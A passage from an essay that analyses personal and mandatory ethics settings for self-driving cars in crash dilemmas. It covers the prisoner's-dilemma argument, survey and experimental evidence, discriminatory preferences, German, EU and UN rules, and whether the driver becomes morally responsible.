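When n is 1, both figures are 0.5. A selfish setting still helps whoever has it, but one person dies either way, so a mandate saves no lives. Pedestrians and drivers are often alone, so Gogoll and Müller's argument might not apply to many dilemmas.

But it excludes them only if the two people are in equal danger. In Contissa and colleagues' example of an extreme setting, staying on course will certainly kill a pedestrian, while swerving has a 10 percent chance of killing the passenger. If Anna is equally likely to be either person, her risk of death is 0.05 when all cars are impartial and 0.5 when all cars protect their passengers regardless of the danger to others. Real crashes probably rarely put both sides in equal danger, so selfish settings can cause large losses even when there is only one person on each side.

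The second step, that everyone is sometimes inside the car and sometimes outside, is roughly true of many people. An article in ERCIM News notes that someone may be a pedestrian in the morning, a cyclist during the day and a passenger in the evening. The step is much less true of a person who drives everywhere. Suppose Anna would be the occupant in 80 percent of the one-against-three dilemmas she might face. Her risk would be 0.8 if all cars were impartial and only 0.2 if all were selfish. In such dilemmas, a common impartial rule benefits only people who would be the occupant less than half the time. That must include most people, because three of the four people in each dilemma are outside the car, but it doesn't include everyone, so the seventh step is wrong to claim that a mandate is in everyone's interest.

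People who never ride have no setting to choose, so they can't cooperate or defect and aren't players in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet a man who walks everywhere gains more from a mandate than anybody, because his risk in this case is 0 if all cars are impartial and 1 if all are selfish. Gogoll and Müller explain why drivers might agree on a rule to protect themselves from one another, but their argument gives drivers no reason to include him. Whether drivers may endanger him without his consent is a separate question.

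### Drivers who don't choose selfishly

The fifth step predicts what drivers will do, and experiments can test that prediction. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked Americans to program a car in advance for a dilemma in a tunnel. The car could hit five pedestrians or swerve into a wall and endanger the driver. Participants believed three other owners were programming their cars at the same time, but software was playing those owners.

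In one experiment with 200 people, hitting the wall always carried a 90 percent risk of serious injury or death for the driver. Some participants read that 55, 70 or 85 percent of people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk. Others read that only 5, 20 or 35 percent had. After each round, participants learned what the other three owners had done, which roughly matched what they had read. People chose the wall more often when others seemed to choose it, but even those who thought most others were protecting themselves often chose it.

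In another experiment, 111 people said how much danger the pedestrians had to be in before the car should swerve. On average, they wanted the car to swerve even when the risk to the pedestrians was lower than the risk to the driver. This makes sense for people who care about how many people are at risk, since there were five pedestrians and one driver.

De Melo and colleagues conclude that people don't inevitably end up choosing selfishly, contrary to Gogoll and Müller's prediction. The experiments make that prediction less likely, but participants risked nothing, and the researchers deliberately attached no payoffs to the choices. Participants were also never among the pedestrians, so they didn't experience facing other people's selfish cars. And drivers can influence each other in both directions. If a driver hears that most cars protect their occupants, she becomes more likely to choose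 that too, so even if most drivers chose generously at first, they might not continue to.

The same team's earlier paper, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), found that programming a car in advance makes people more cooperative. Participants chose between personal comfort and the environment. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans in groups of four decided ten times whether to turn on a car's air conditioner. Those who programmed the decision beforehand turned it off more often than those who decided in the moment. The researchers think this is because short-term selfish rewards stand out less when people decide ahead of time.

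*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar result for a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also found that participants wrongly expected the artificial agents to contribute less than people did. Both results are encouraging for Riehle's proposal, in which a machine would collect a driver's values in advance, though giving up cool air is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's life.

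A few selfish drivers can do some harm even if most drivers are unselfish. Suppose one car in five is selfish in the one-against-three case. The average risk is then 0.35, which is much closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. But the risk is 0.40 for a driver with an impartial car and only 0.15 for a driver with a selfish one. The considerate drivers are in more danger than they would be under a common rule, and the selfish ones are in less. Some considerate drivers would presumably get tired of this and change their settings.

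### Moral values or a buyer's wishes

Gogoll and Müller's drivers choose whatever makes them safest, but Riehle's machine is supposed to encode a driver's moral values, which can differ from what she wants as a buyer. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents thought it right for a car to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians, but were reluctant to buy one that would. A machine that followed their moral judgments would minimise deaths in such cases, and there would be no prisoner's dilemma.

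Krügel and Uhl see this as an opportunity. When people drive, their immediate interests override their principles, but a self-driving car could hold them to principles they chose in advance. This may be Riehle's best answer to Gogoll and Müller. The knob's defenders can't use it as easily, because an egoistic mode openly invites drivers to put themselves first.

Honest answers are hard to get because Anna knows that the questionnaire will control her own car, so she has a reason to describe the car she wants to buy instead of the one she thinks is right. If she says that the car should always protect her, her answer doesn't show whether she believes this is right or only wants it. Even if the machine could separate the two and use only her moral views, she might refuse to buy the resulting car despite approving of it.

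### What a mandatory setting would cost

That refusal is also the main practical objection to a mandatory setting. It is the utility paradox that Takaguchi and colleagues described, in which a mandate leads to more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. Bonnefon and colleagues had already warned of it. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a game-theoretic paper from the research network CESifo, models it as a trade-off for the regulator.

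Even a small drop in adoption could cancel the benefit of a mandate for impartial cars, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a certain amount of driving. Impartial driverless cars would cause 20 deaths over the same amount, including one in a dilemma. Selfish driverless cars would cause 22, because the dilemma would then kill three people.

- If 60 percent of driving is driverless and all those cars are selfish, 53.2 people die.
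- If a mandate makes those cars impartial and adoption stays at 60 percent, 52 people die.
- If the mandate reduces adoption to 50 percent, 60 people die.

In this example, the mandate leads to more deaths overall if adoption falls below 58.5 percent. The rarer dilemmas are, the fewer buyers a mandate can lose before it does more harm than good.

But it isn't clear that a mandate would deter many buyers in 2026. The Americans surveyed in 2015 had just imagined a car that would kill them. Waymo's passengers already ride without choosing what the car would do in a dilemma, and most probably never think about it. A law stating openly that the car might sacrifice them could change that, at least while it was in the news.

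The other objection is that the state would be settling a moral dispute. Gogoll and Müller can answer that the rule rests on a shared interest, so the state doesn't have to declare anyone's moral view correct. This answer works for drivers who care only about their own risk. A driver who believes that a car must never turn towards a bystander, or that a child's life should count for more, loses something that Anna's table doesn't measure.

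States sometimes override people's convictions to protect others, and Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of requiring vaccinations before children start school. Leaving the choice to drivers also takes a side, because it favors the view that drivers may put themselves first. A fairer way to settle the dispute might be to ask the people it affects, and Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on citizens' judgments collected in a popular vote. But that would replace the driver's values with a societal consensus, which Riehle rejected from the start. Voters in France and Spain might also want different rules.

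### Formosa's hybrid

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings, but a policy could also combine the two. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, Formosa (2022) argues for mandated default settings with limited user control. He draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Defaults matter a great deal in that research because many people never change them. De Melo and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest that manufacturers consider giving owners some control, within limits that governments and manufacturers set, to encourage adoption.

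Tesla's new speed margin in Europe already has this form, with a default of zero and a cap of 10 percent.

A regulator could apply the same idea to dilemmas by limiting the ethical knob. Suppose the passenger's weight, x, is 0.5 by default and the driver may raise it to 0.6. In the one-against-three case, where every death is certain, the car compares x for swerving with 3 × (1 − x) for staying on course. It stays on course only if x is above 0.75, so even at 0.6 it would swerve and spare the three. With two people outside, the switching point is 0.667, still above the limit. Against one pedestrian in equal danger, a setting of 0.6 protects the passenger without causing extra deaths.

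This limit would prevent the worst collective losses and leave drivers a choice mainly where little is at stake for people as a whole. It wouldn't prevent every loss, because a car at 0.6 would still sometimes hit a pedestrian to spare its passenger a smaller danger.

The regulator might also need to set a lower limit. A driver alone in her car could set x to 0 and give up only her own life. But with three people in the car and one pedestrian in front of it, a setting of 0.2 gives 0.6 for swerving and 0.8 for staying on course, so the car would swerve and kill all three occupants to save one person. Very low settings might therefore be acceptable only for people who travel alone.

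The hybrid also deals with the carmakers' complaint to Riehle, because a customer who doesn't want to answer the question can keep the default. It is less clear whether the hybrid would satisfy buyers who want full protection, because none of the surveys offered a setting that leaned only slightly towards the occupant.

By Riehle's definition, though, a car with this setting would hardly contain a personal moral machine. If a driver never changes the default, her car follows the state's values, which match her own only by luck or because she agrees with them. If her values fall outside the limits, the car is designed to misrepresent them. Even a driver whose values fall within the limits has set only one number, while the definition covers her whole value system.

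A more ambitious hybrid could run a full personal moral machine that applied the driver's values whenever the law allowed more than one manoeuvre. In Riehle's case, a rule that minimised deaths would forbid the car to hit the three children. The car would then use the driver's values to choose between killing the old lady and killing the driver. Anna, who decided on reflection to hit the old lady, would get what she wanted, but a driver who thought it worse to kill the old lady than the children would not, because his car would have to kill either her or him.

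## People outside the car and the settings the law forbids

A man who walks everywhere has no setting of his own, but other people's settings could kill him. If Anna sets her car to protect her, it may hit him because of a value he doesn't share and has never heard of. Millar could compare a driver to a patient refusing treatment because a driver's convictions are a good guide to what should happen to that driver. It is much harder to see why those convictions should decide what happens to a stranger.

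Riehle could reply that pedestrians have never agreed to anyone's values. When a human driver swerves, nobody asks the people on the pavement first, and a rule made by the state also binds people who dislike it. But the man can vote on the state's rule and look it up before he crosses the road, which he can't do with the values stored in Anna's car. Anna also has more to justify than a driver who swerves by reflex, because she has had time to think about people like him.

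### Bracanović's case against personal settings

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović attacks personal settings from two directions, Kant's ethics and utilitarianism (the view that people should do whatever brings the most good to everyone affected). He assumes that most drivers would have the car save them, however many other people it killed. He makes four objections:

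1. A driver who chooses such a setting acts selfishly, which for Kant is the opposite of acting morally. A setting based on attitudes to race, sex, ethnicity or age would be just as bad, even if it did nothing for the driver's own safety.
2. The driver uses other people merely as means to her own survival.
3. She counts her own life for more than other people's, while utilitarians want her to be as impartial as a spectator with no stake in the result.
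4. If most cars protect their passengers at any cost, more people will die on the roads.

These objections mostly assume that drivers are selfish, and the evidence for that is mixed. Bracanović relies on Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys and on what seems to be Robohub's small reader poll, but most people in the later surveys in the UK and Japan didn't choose a car that puts its occupants first. Millar's very old driver, who would always die for a child, is not selfish. So the objections work better against the egoistic mode of the ethical knob than against personal settings in general, unless the prisoner's dilemma leads generous drivers to choose selfish settings.

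### Whether the car uses the pedestrian

The charge of using people merely as means is different, because it could apply to a well-meaning driver too. Kant allows us to use people who consent or whose consent we can reasonably presume. Bracanović, for example, uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver uses him to earn a wage. He contrasts this with a plane crash survivor on a desert island who kills the other survivor in his sleep and eats him. He thinks a selfish car resembles the killer, since nobody can presume that a stranger would agree to be run over to keep the car from hitting the back of a truck.

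The killer on the island needs his victim because there is nothing else to eat, but Anna doesn't need the pedestrian. If her car stays on course to avoid a wall and kills a man in the road, his death is a side effect of saving her, since she would have been just as safe if he had stayed at home. The truck example depends on why the car hits the stranger. If the car steers into him because his body will slow it down, it uses him, but if it steers around the truck and he happens to be standing there, it doesn't.

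The argument still fails when consent is lacking, because consent distinguishes acceptable use of a person from use merely as a means, and that distinction applies only if someone is being used. A neighbour whose drilling keeps a family awake acts without their consent, but he isn't using them for anything.

A Kantian could drop the word "use" and say that Anna fails to respect the pedestrian as someone whose life matters as much as hers. That seems right if a car kills a stranger to spare its passenger a 2 percent risk of dying. The objection is less convincing if Anna has set her car to count everyone equally. Most people have reason to accept such a setting, as Gogoll and Müller argue, and the man who walks everywhere has the most to gain from it. The fact that he never consented is therefore a serious objection to settings that favour the driver, but a fairly weak one to settings that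 don't.

### A car with no setting

Bracanović doesn't want the state to choose either. He argues that a mandatory setting would take away people's power to make their own moral decisions where it matters most, and that the state itself would then be using people merely as means. He compares a car that minimises deaths to doctors who kill a healthy man so that his organs can save five dying patients. Most utilitarians reject the killing even though it saves a net four lives, because it would make people afraid of hospitals. Bracanović expects that people would similarly fear traffic if they all knew that a car might sacrifice them because they were outnumbered on a particular street.

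So he recommends having no ethics setting. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives than having none, but claims that having none would save more lives than personal settings and do less moral damage than either kind of setting.

The hospital comparison has the same flaw as the island. The doctors need the healthy man's organs, while a car that turns away from five people would still save them if the person it hits weren't there. The fear also applies to cars without ethics settings. A pedestrian killed by such a car was also in the wrong place at the wrong time, and could have lived by crossing another street. Bracanović says he is pointing out a conceptual similarity and leaves open how people would actually feel.

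He gives no data for the claim that personal settings would lead to more deaths. The survey by Takaguchi and colleagues allows a rough check. Suppose a car must kill either everyone inside it or everyone in front of it, and a car with no setting is equally likely to do either. The table shows the average number of deaths per dilemma if drivers chose settings in the same proportions as the survey's respondents.

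| | British choices | Japanese choices | No setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occupant, three pedestrians | 1.54 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Three occupants, one pedestrian | 1.54 | 2.17 | 2 |

Personal settings do worse in only one of the four comparisons, and that is because so many Japanese respondents would generously sacrifice everyone in a full car to save one pedestrian. Real drivers may be more selfish than survey respondents. But when one occupant faces three pedestrians, a coin toss would do as well as personal settings only if at least half of all drivers put the occupant first.

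A real car without a setting would follow its ordinary driving software rather than choose at random. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) point out in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* that this software would in effect determine whom the car protects, without having been designed to do so. Such software can be hard to predict or explain. Engineers could make it more predictable by having the car always brake and stay in its lane, but that policy would settle who dies in most dilemmas, even though it doesn't mention anybody. It would tend to favour the passengers, because the pedestrian is usually straight ahead and the passengers have airbags and a steel frame around them.

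It might still be the best policy, since it is simple and a pedestrian could learn what to expect from it. But it also affects who is harmed, just as a setting does, and it would let Riehle's imagined owner once again excuse himself by saying that the car had merely braked.

### The discriminatory driver

Suppose a driver called Victor answers the machine's questions honestly. He isn't selfish and would give up his life for a child he has never met, provided the child is of his own race. He thinks people of other races matter less. If Victor's car can identify people's race, a machine that accurately reflects his values will steer towards someone of another race to spare someone of his own. If the manufacturer removes this preference, the car is less dangerous, but by Riehle's definition it no longer contains a personal moral machine.

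Riehle could say that Victor's racism isn't a moral value, so the machine shouldn't encode it. But somebody would then have to decide which of Victor's convictions count as moral, and Riehle objected in 2015 to society settling such questions for the driver. The machine could instead encode only what Victor would endorse after careful reflection. That might remove some prejudices but not all, because some people have thought about theirs for years and kept them.

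Human drivers have prejudices too, but someone with half a second to swerve can hardly act on them. A personal moral machine would give Victor as much time as he needed to act on his.

Most people would agree to overrule Victor. What to do about age is less obvious, since Riehle's own example sets an old lady against three children, and many people think it matters who has longer to live. The Moral Machine experiment also found preferences for sparing people of higher social status (a difference of 0.35 in the probability of being spared), fit people over unfit people (0.16) and women over men (0.12). *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports these figures along with evidence that forced choices exaggerate some of them. When Bigman and Gray gave 843 Americans the option of equal treatment, 61.1 percent wanted the car to treat young and old equally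 and 38.8 percent wanted it to save the young.

Awad and colleagues replied that their users could correct their results with a slider, and that the strong preference for the young remained. Paulo and colleagues suspect that users didn't want to contradict the choices they had just made. They add that "equal treatment" could mean either ignoring people's ages or choosing at random. But even on Bigman and Gray's lower figure, well over a third of drivers might ask for a car that discriminates by age.

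### Excluding some settings

Soltanzadeh and colleagues defend personal settings but would let regulators forbid any that discriminate by race or gender. They compare this to seat belt laws, which restrict freedom slightly to prevent severe harm. The case for forbidding Victor's setting is stronger than the case for seat belt laws, because seat belts mainly protect the wearer, while forbidding his setting would protect other people.

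They give two reasons why this is compatible with respecting Victor's autonomy. The first is that, on one theory, respecting someone's autonomy means helping him become more autonomous, and racist ideas that Victor absorbed from an oppressive culture hinder this. This is hard to reconcile with a personal moral machine, since the manufacturer would be deleting Victor's values while claiming to promote his autonomy. Their second reason, which is simpler and better, is that manufacturers have a duty to let users decide but a stronger duty not to help them harm others.

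That second reason could exclude much more than racism. A car that always protects its passengers also harms other people, yet Soltanzadeh and colleagues give it as an ordinary example of a setting. They could reply that Anna is allowed to care more about her own life than a stranger's, but nobody is allowed to care less about a stranger because of his race. Many people would accept that distinction, but because the stranger dies in both cases, it needs a separate argument.

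### Small preferences in many cars

Filtering out the Victors wouldn't address preferences that seem harmless in any one car. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, worries about decisions that look defensible individually but together put the same people in danger. Liu mainly has in mind fleets that share code, or software that learns similar behavior from similar goals. Personal settings would make cars less uniform, which should help, but drivers can have similar preferences without coordinating.

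Bigman and Gray's figures illustrate this across many dilemmas, each between one young person and one old person. If 38.8 percent of cars always spare the young and the rest, whose drivers want equal treatment, toss a coin, the old person dies in about 69 percent of cases. Old people would die more than twice as often as young people even though most drivers wanted to treat them equally, and nobody could find the cause by examining a single crash.

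Liu also thinks that letting occupants choose distorts the original trolley problem. The person at the lever has nothing to gain or lose, while a driver has an interest in surviving and a manufacturer has an interest in pleasing her. People outside the car would struggle to complain of discrimination, because the law prohibits unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex, and lacking access to a self-driving car is hardly such a ground. Liu proposes including pedestrians when society decides how cars should behave, which he compares to asking the workers tied to the trolley tracks what they think.

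### Human rights and survey preferences

Asking the public doesn't remove the problem if the public's preferences are discriminatory. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of that right on grounds such as sex, race, property or "other status". If a government required cars to follow the average answers from the Moral Machine experiment, an old woman would get less protection than a child, and a homeless man less than an executive. This would be unequal protection, however large the majority behind those answers.

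The philosopher John Harris goes further and calls the experiment useless, arguing that nobody can discover what is right by counting votes. Paulo and colleagues reply that lawmakers in a democracy may learn from what people prefer, as long as the resulting law respects constitutional rights. But they accept that some majorities should be ignored. If 70 percent of a population were elderly and voted for cars to save the elderly, the result would carry little moral authority.

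A personal moral machine avoids Harris's complaint about voting, because Victor's values apply only to his car. But it makes the discrimination problem worse, since a legislature would at least have to defend a racist rule in public. Victor doesn't violate the Convention by holding his views, because it binds states rather than private drivers, but the state has a duty to protect people from avoidable dangers. It would struggle to explain why it had approved his car.

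### What German law rules out

Germany was the first country to write some of this into law. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister, with lawyers and philosophers among its members, published a set of rules for automated driving. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, has four parts:

- The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
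- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission's members couldn't agree on how to reconcile the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries. They held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several. But they also considered that a rule fixed in advance might be in everyone's interest, including those who later die because of it, if it reduces each person's risk equally.

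Anna helped create the risk by going for a drive, so her car may not sacrifice the old lady to save her. Yet the commission also said that nobody has a duty to die for others, which makes it hard to justify steering Anna into the wall. Bracanović notes that the commission thought it paternalistic for the state to prescribe one correct choice in such situations. Riehle would agree, but the rest of rule 9 would forbid much of what his machine might encode.

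The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted only part of this. It requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life above everything else. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weight them by personal characteristics, which rules out Victor's setting. But the Act neither bans offsetting victims nor requires the car to save the larger group, so it doesn't settle whether a car should turn away from five people towards one.

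Paulo and colleagues call the German rules on dilemmas ambiguous. They argue that if the law makes no choice, everyone may die so that the law can remain "blameless", and that the state's duty to protect life might even require it to save some people at the expense of others. Until the law settles the question, manufacturers still have to program something, so the decision is theirs unless drivers get a say.

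A Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their passengers first. Later, a German decree of 2022 added a rule that if a car can save its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not treat protecting those people as less important.

### The European and UN rules

The European Union adopted nearly the same limits in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It also must not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. Because the system may not "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics, the ban presumably applies whether the weights come from an engineer or from Victor's questionnaire.

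The ban is unclear in places. Under another clause, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable road users are. That probably means leaving more room for cyclists than for lorries, but a child is also more vulnerable than an adult. A car can also discriminate without considering personal characteristics. Liu cites Lin's point that a car set to protect its occupants might choose to hit the lightest object in its way, which would put children in more danger even though nobody had programmed it to consider age.

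In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must present a safety case demonstrating that its system is safe enough. This limits how much danger a car may create. But two equally safe cars can put different people at risk, so a safety test can't replace an explicit ban like the European one.

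Arizona's 2021 law on driverless cars is much looser. It requires a car to reduce the risk of a crash if its driving system fails, but has no provision on choosing between victims.

### What a driver could still encode

Under the European rule, a car may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than its passengers', so the passenger's weight on the ethical knob, x, can't be higher than 0.5. This makes the whole egoistic half of the knob illegal, as well as a compromise that lets drivers go up to 0.6. The altruistic half seems to remain legal, because the rule protects only people outside. A driver alone in her car could probably set x to 0.2, although the manufacturer would still have to show that the car kept risks to its occupants as low as it should.

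The regulation might also allow some of a driver's other values. It leaves unclear whether the car must save the larger group, so one driver could set the car to minimise deaths and another could set it never to turn towards a bystander. Views about fault are harder to classify. Running across a motorway is an action, unlike age or sex, but the regulation doesn't define personal characteristics. Anna's wish to give her own son extra weight if he is in the road would probably not be allowed, since it would give other children less weight.

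This means only that a manufacturer might be able to offer these options and get the car approved, not that drivers have a right to choose.

In Riehle's original dilemma, Anna decides after careful thought that her car should hit the old lady, because Anna is raising a son alone. The law wouldn't let the car count the old lady's age against her or prefer Anna's life to hers, whatever Anna's reasons. The car could let Anna die or, if she left the matter open, perhaps choose at random between the two. Millar's very old driver would keep more of her choice, since she could still have her car spare people outside at the cost of her own life. But the setting would have to cover everybody outside the car, because a car that sacrificed her only for children would be weighting people by age.

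## Whether the driver becomes morally responsible

Suppose the law lets Anna encode some of her values, and her car later kills the old lady because of them. Riehle wants Anna to be responsible for this death. But in 2015, before he defined his machine, Riehle held that a driver who is asleep when her car runs someone over is still to blame, possibly along with a manufacturer that made false promises about the car's reliability. If Anna is to blame simply because she let the car drive while she slept, she is to blame whatever its software contains, so encoding her values adds nothing to her responsibility.

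The machine could still affect Anna's responsibility if using a dangerous device and choosing its victim are separate things to answer for. Anyone who owns a self-driving car has chosen to use a dangerous device, so the machine would have to make Anna responsible specifically for her car killing the old lady rather than the children.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what happened only if she had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing. A driver whose brakes fail lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that someone else mislabelled lacks knowledge. We would blame them only if they had ignored a sign of the problem, such as a warning light or a broken seal.

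Machines that learn make both conditions harder to meet. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces this worry to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we look for a fault in what its designer or owner did, because they control how it operates. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither of them programmed. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that they will do some things that nobody is responsible for.

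A harm of this kind is called a responsibility gap. According to Soltanzadeh and colleagues, one occurs when an outcome matters morally and somebody could have controlled it, yet nobody can bear responsibility for it. In their example, a society with very few thunderstorms decides not to require expensive lightning rods, and lightning then kills people in a building without one. A rod would have saved them, but the builder followed the rules, the lawmakers relied on good evidence, and the rod manufacturers sold nothing faulty.

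There may be no responsibility gap in this case, since people can act reasonably and others can still die. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard thinks the same about machines. In Tigard's view, if it isn't appropriate to blame any human, the demand for somebody to blame was mistaken and there is no gap to fill. Riehle's imagined owner is a better example of a gap, because he chose to use the car and benefits from it, yet treats the old lady's death as no concern of his.

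Danaher reports that experts appointed by the European Commission distinguish between having no one to explain a crash publicly, no one to blame for it, and no one to pay for it. An insurer can pay without having done anything wrong. Riehle's machine is mainly meant to ensure that there is someone to explain the crash and take the blame.

### How a setting could give the driver control

Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue that ethics settings narrow the responsibility gap. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

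1. We can look for a responsible person only when somebody could have controlled the outcome.
2. In an ordinary car, a driver facing a dilemma has a split second and can only react. In a self-driving car with no setting, the result depends on software that may seem to act at random.
3. With a setting, people can think about such cases beforehand and decide what the car should do.
4. The outcome then depends on a decision that a human made.
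5. So the manufacturer is responsible for providing the setting, and the user is responsible for what she chooses.

They compare settings to bicycle helmets. Before helmets existed, nobody could control the risk of a head injury in a fall. Once helmets existed, manufacturers became responsible for making them safe and riders for wearing them.

The first four steps apply equally to a mandatory setting, since a parliament's rule is also a human decision. So the argument is a good reason not to leave the matter to unpredictable software, but no reason to prefer the driver's decision to the parliament's. Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue separately for the driver's decision, because they see choosing for oneself as part of autonomy.

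A footnote in Soltanzadeh and colleagues' paper causes more trouble for Riehle. They treat a setting as a command, such as "protect the passengers", that a machine isn't meant to learn or readjust. But a personal moral machine learns its owner's values by inferring them from her answers. Their argument therefore covers Riehle's machine only as far as the driver tells it what to do.

### Anna, Ben and Clara

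Three drivers can show how much this matters. In each case, the car faces Riehle's dilemma and hits the old lady.

Anna read a list of rules and picked one under which her car kills as few people as possible and protects her if the numbers are equal. She can work out that here the car must avoid the children and protect her over the old lady. She had control and could foresee the result, so she is responsible for it in roughly the sense Riehle wants. She may still not deserve blame, because her rule may have been reasonable.

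Ben answered a hundred paired dilemmas, and software estimated his weights. None of the dilemmas resembled the situation in which the car hit the old lady. It hit her because her score came out slightly below his own, and Ben is astonished when he hears about it. He gave his answers freely and knew the car would use them, so he can't say he had nothing to do with it. But he had only about as much control over this result as a reader has over what an online bookshop recommends next.

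Clara never opened the menu, so her car followed the regulator's default, which is the same as Anna's rule. If Clara had read the default and liked it, she would be in nearly the same position as Anna, since leaving a setting alone can be a choice. If she never read it, she might be negligent, and Soltanzadeh and colleagues point out that people can be responsible for harm they negligently failed to prevent. But it seems harsh to call her negligent for relying on a rule the regulator thought suitable for everyone.

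| | What the driver decided | Could the driver foresee this result? | Who can best answer for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A rule stated in words | Yes, by applying the rule | Anna |
| Ben | A hundred other cases | Hardly | Ben in part, and whoever designed the software |
| Clara | Nothing, or to keep the default | Only if she had read it | Whoever set the default |

Riehle wants the machine to encode a driver's whole value system, which would move every driver closer to Ben's position. If outcomes differ in six features, each with three possible values, there are 729 outcomes and 265,356 pairs of outcomes. A driver who answers 100 questions has then decided roughly one pair in 2,650. With eight features, she has decided roughly one in 215,000. The extra features let the machine represent her values in finer detail, but it has to infer a larger share of its decisions from the same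 100 answers.

A personal moral machine could even work without the driver answering any questions. In a comment under his own post, Riehle asked a reader whether he was suggesting that the car watch the driver in action and infer what the driver would want in a dilemma. Such a machine might copy the driver well, but the driver's only choice would have been to switch it on.

Anna's rule also covers many cases she never imagined, but she can apply it herself, and so can anyone who wants to check whether the car followed it. Ben could come closer to Anna's position by reviewing a sample of his machine's decisions and saying which ones he accepts. He would then share responsibility for those he accepted, and perhaps for very similar ones, but he would have to answer another question for each decision he reviewed.

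### Whether a faithful copy is enough

Riehle might reply that Ben's astonishment doesn't matter if the machine correctly predicted what he would choose. If Ben thinks it over and agrees that he would have chosen to hit the old lady, then on Riehle's view the choice was his.

Even if the machine accurately predicts what Ben, the driver, would do, that alone doesn't make its decision his. If a stranger who shared all of Ben's values climbed into the car while Ben was asleep, grabbed the wheel and did exactly what Ben would have done, nobody would blame Ben. Ben is more closely connected to the machine only because he answered its questions and switched it on, so the question is still how much he decided by doing those things.

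A better defence is that people are sometimes responsible for things that reveal what they care about, even if they didn't choose them. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't choose to forget, but the friend may fairly resent it as a sign of how little she matters to them. In the same way, a swerve could reveal how little Ben cares about old people.

This explains why most people would condemn Victor, the racist driver. But we would condemn him for his values even if his car never hit anyone, so his values don't explain what makes a particular death his doing. The forgetting also took place in the friend's own mind, whereas Ben took no part in the calculation that produced his car's result.

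### Moving responsibility to the customer

Lin objects that an ethics setting "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer". Riehle wants the customer to have this responsibility, but Lin's complaint is that moving it doesn't resolve the moral question. Somebody still has to decide whether the car should hit the old lady, and buying a car doesn't make the customer better at deciding this.

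Holding the driver responsible is also suspiciously convenient for the carmaker. Danaher discusses "agency laundering", in which someone hides their part in a harm by handing the decision to something else. Facebook, for example, denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. A carmaker could do this with its customers by choosing which features the questionnaire mentions and how the software turns answers into weights, then saying after a crash that the decision was Ben's.

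But Anna can have some responsibility without the carmaker having any less, because there isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. If a carmaker offers a setting that would kill a stranger to spare the owner a bruise, the carmaker is responsible for offering it and the owner is responsible for choosing it. Lin's objection works against carmakers who see the setting as a way to avoid responsibility, but it doesn't show that Anna has none.

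The danger is greater for Ben. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human user who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little say in how it was designed or run. Schwendinger (2024) recounts in *It wasn't me. Responsibility for accidents with autonomous vehicles* that after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the backup driver was charged with negligent homicide, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The driver had been watching a television talent show, so she wasn't blameless, but the software reportedly had serious safety flaws too.

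Schwendinger proposes dividing responsibility by speed, so that whoever allows a car to go faster bears more of it after a crash. This would work well for something like Tesla's speed profiles, because a driver who picks a fast profile knows what it does, and her choice affects everyone she passes. The proposal wouldn't help with Ben's weights, which have nothing to do with how fast he wanted to go.

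### Deciding in advance

Lin also warns that an injury resulting from an ethics setting "may be premeditated if it's foreseen". A human driver who swerves in half a second and kills a cyclist has had no time to consider anyone's interests, and we usually pity her more than we blame her. Anna made her decision weeks earlier, sitting in an armchair. People normally think that planning makes a killing worse. (Whether a court would regard her foresight as intent is a separate matter.)

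Planning makes murder worse because the murderer had time to change his mind and still wanted his victim dead. Anna doesn't want anybody dead, and her rule applies only when the car will hurt someone whatever it does. Doctors who plan how to share out ventilators before an epidemic also know that some patients will die under their plan. Most of us would still prefer it to an exhausted doctor's guess, because they had time to take advice and notice their own prejudices. Soltanzadeh and colleagues cite Lin himself for the point that settings turn reactions into deliberate decisions, but they count this as a benefit.

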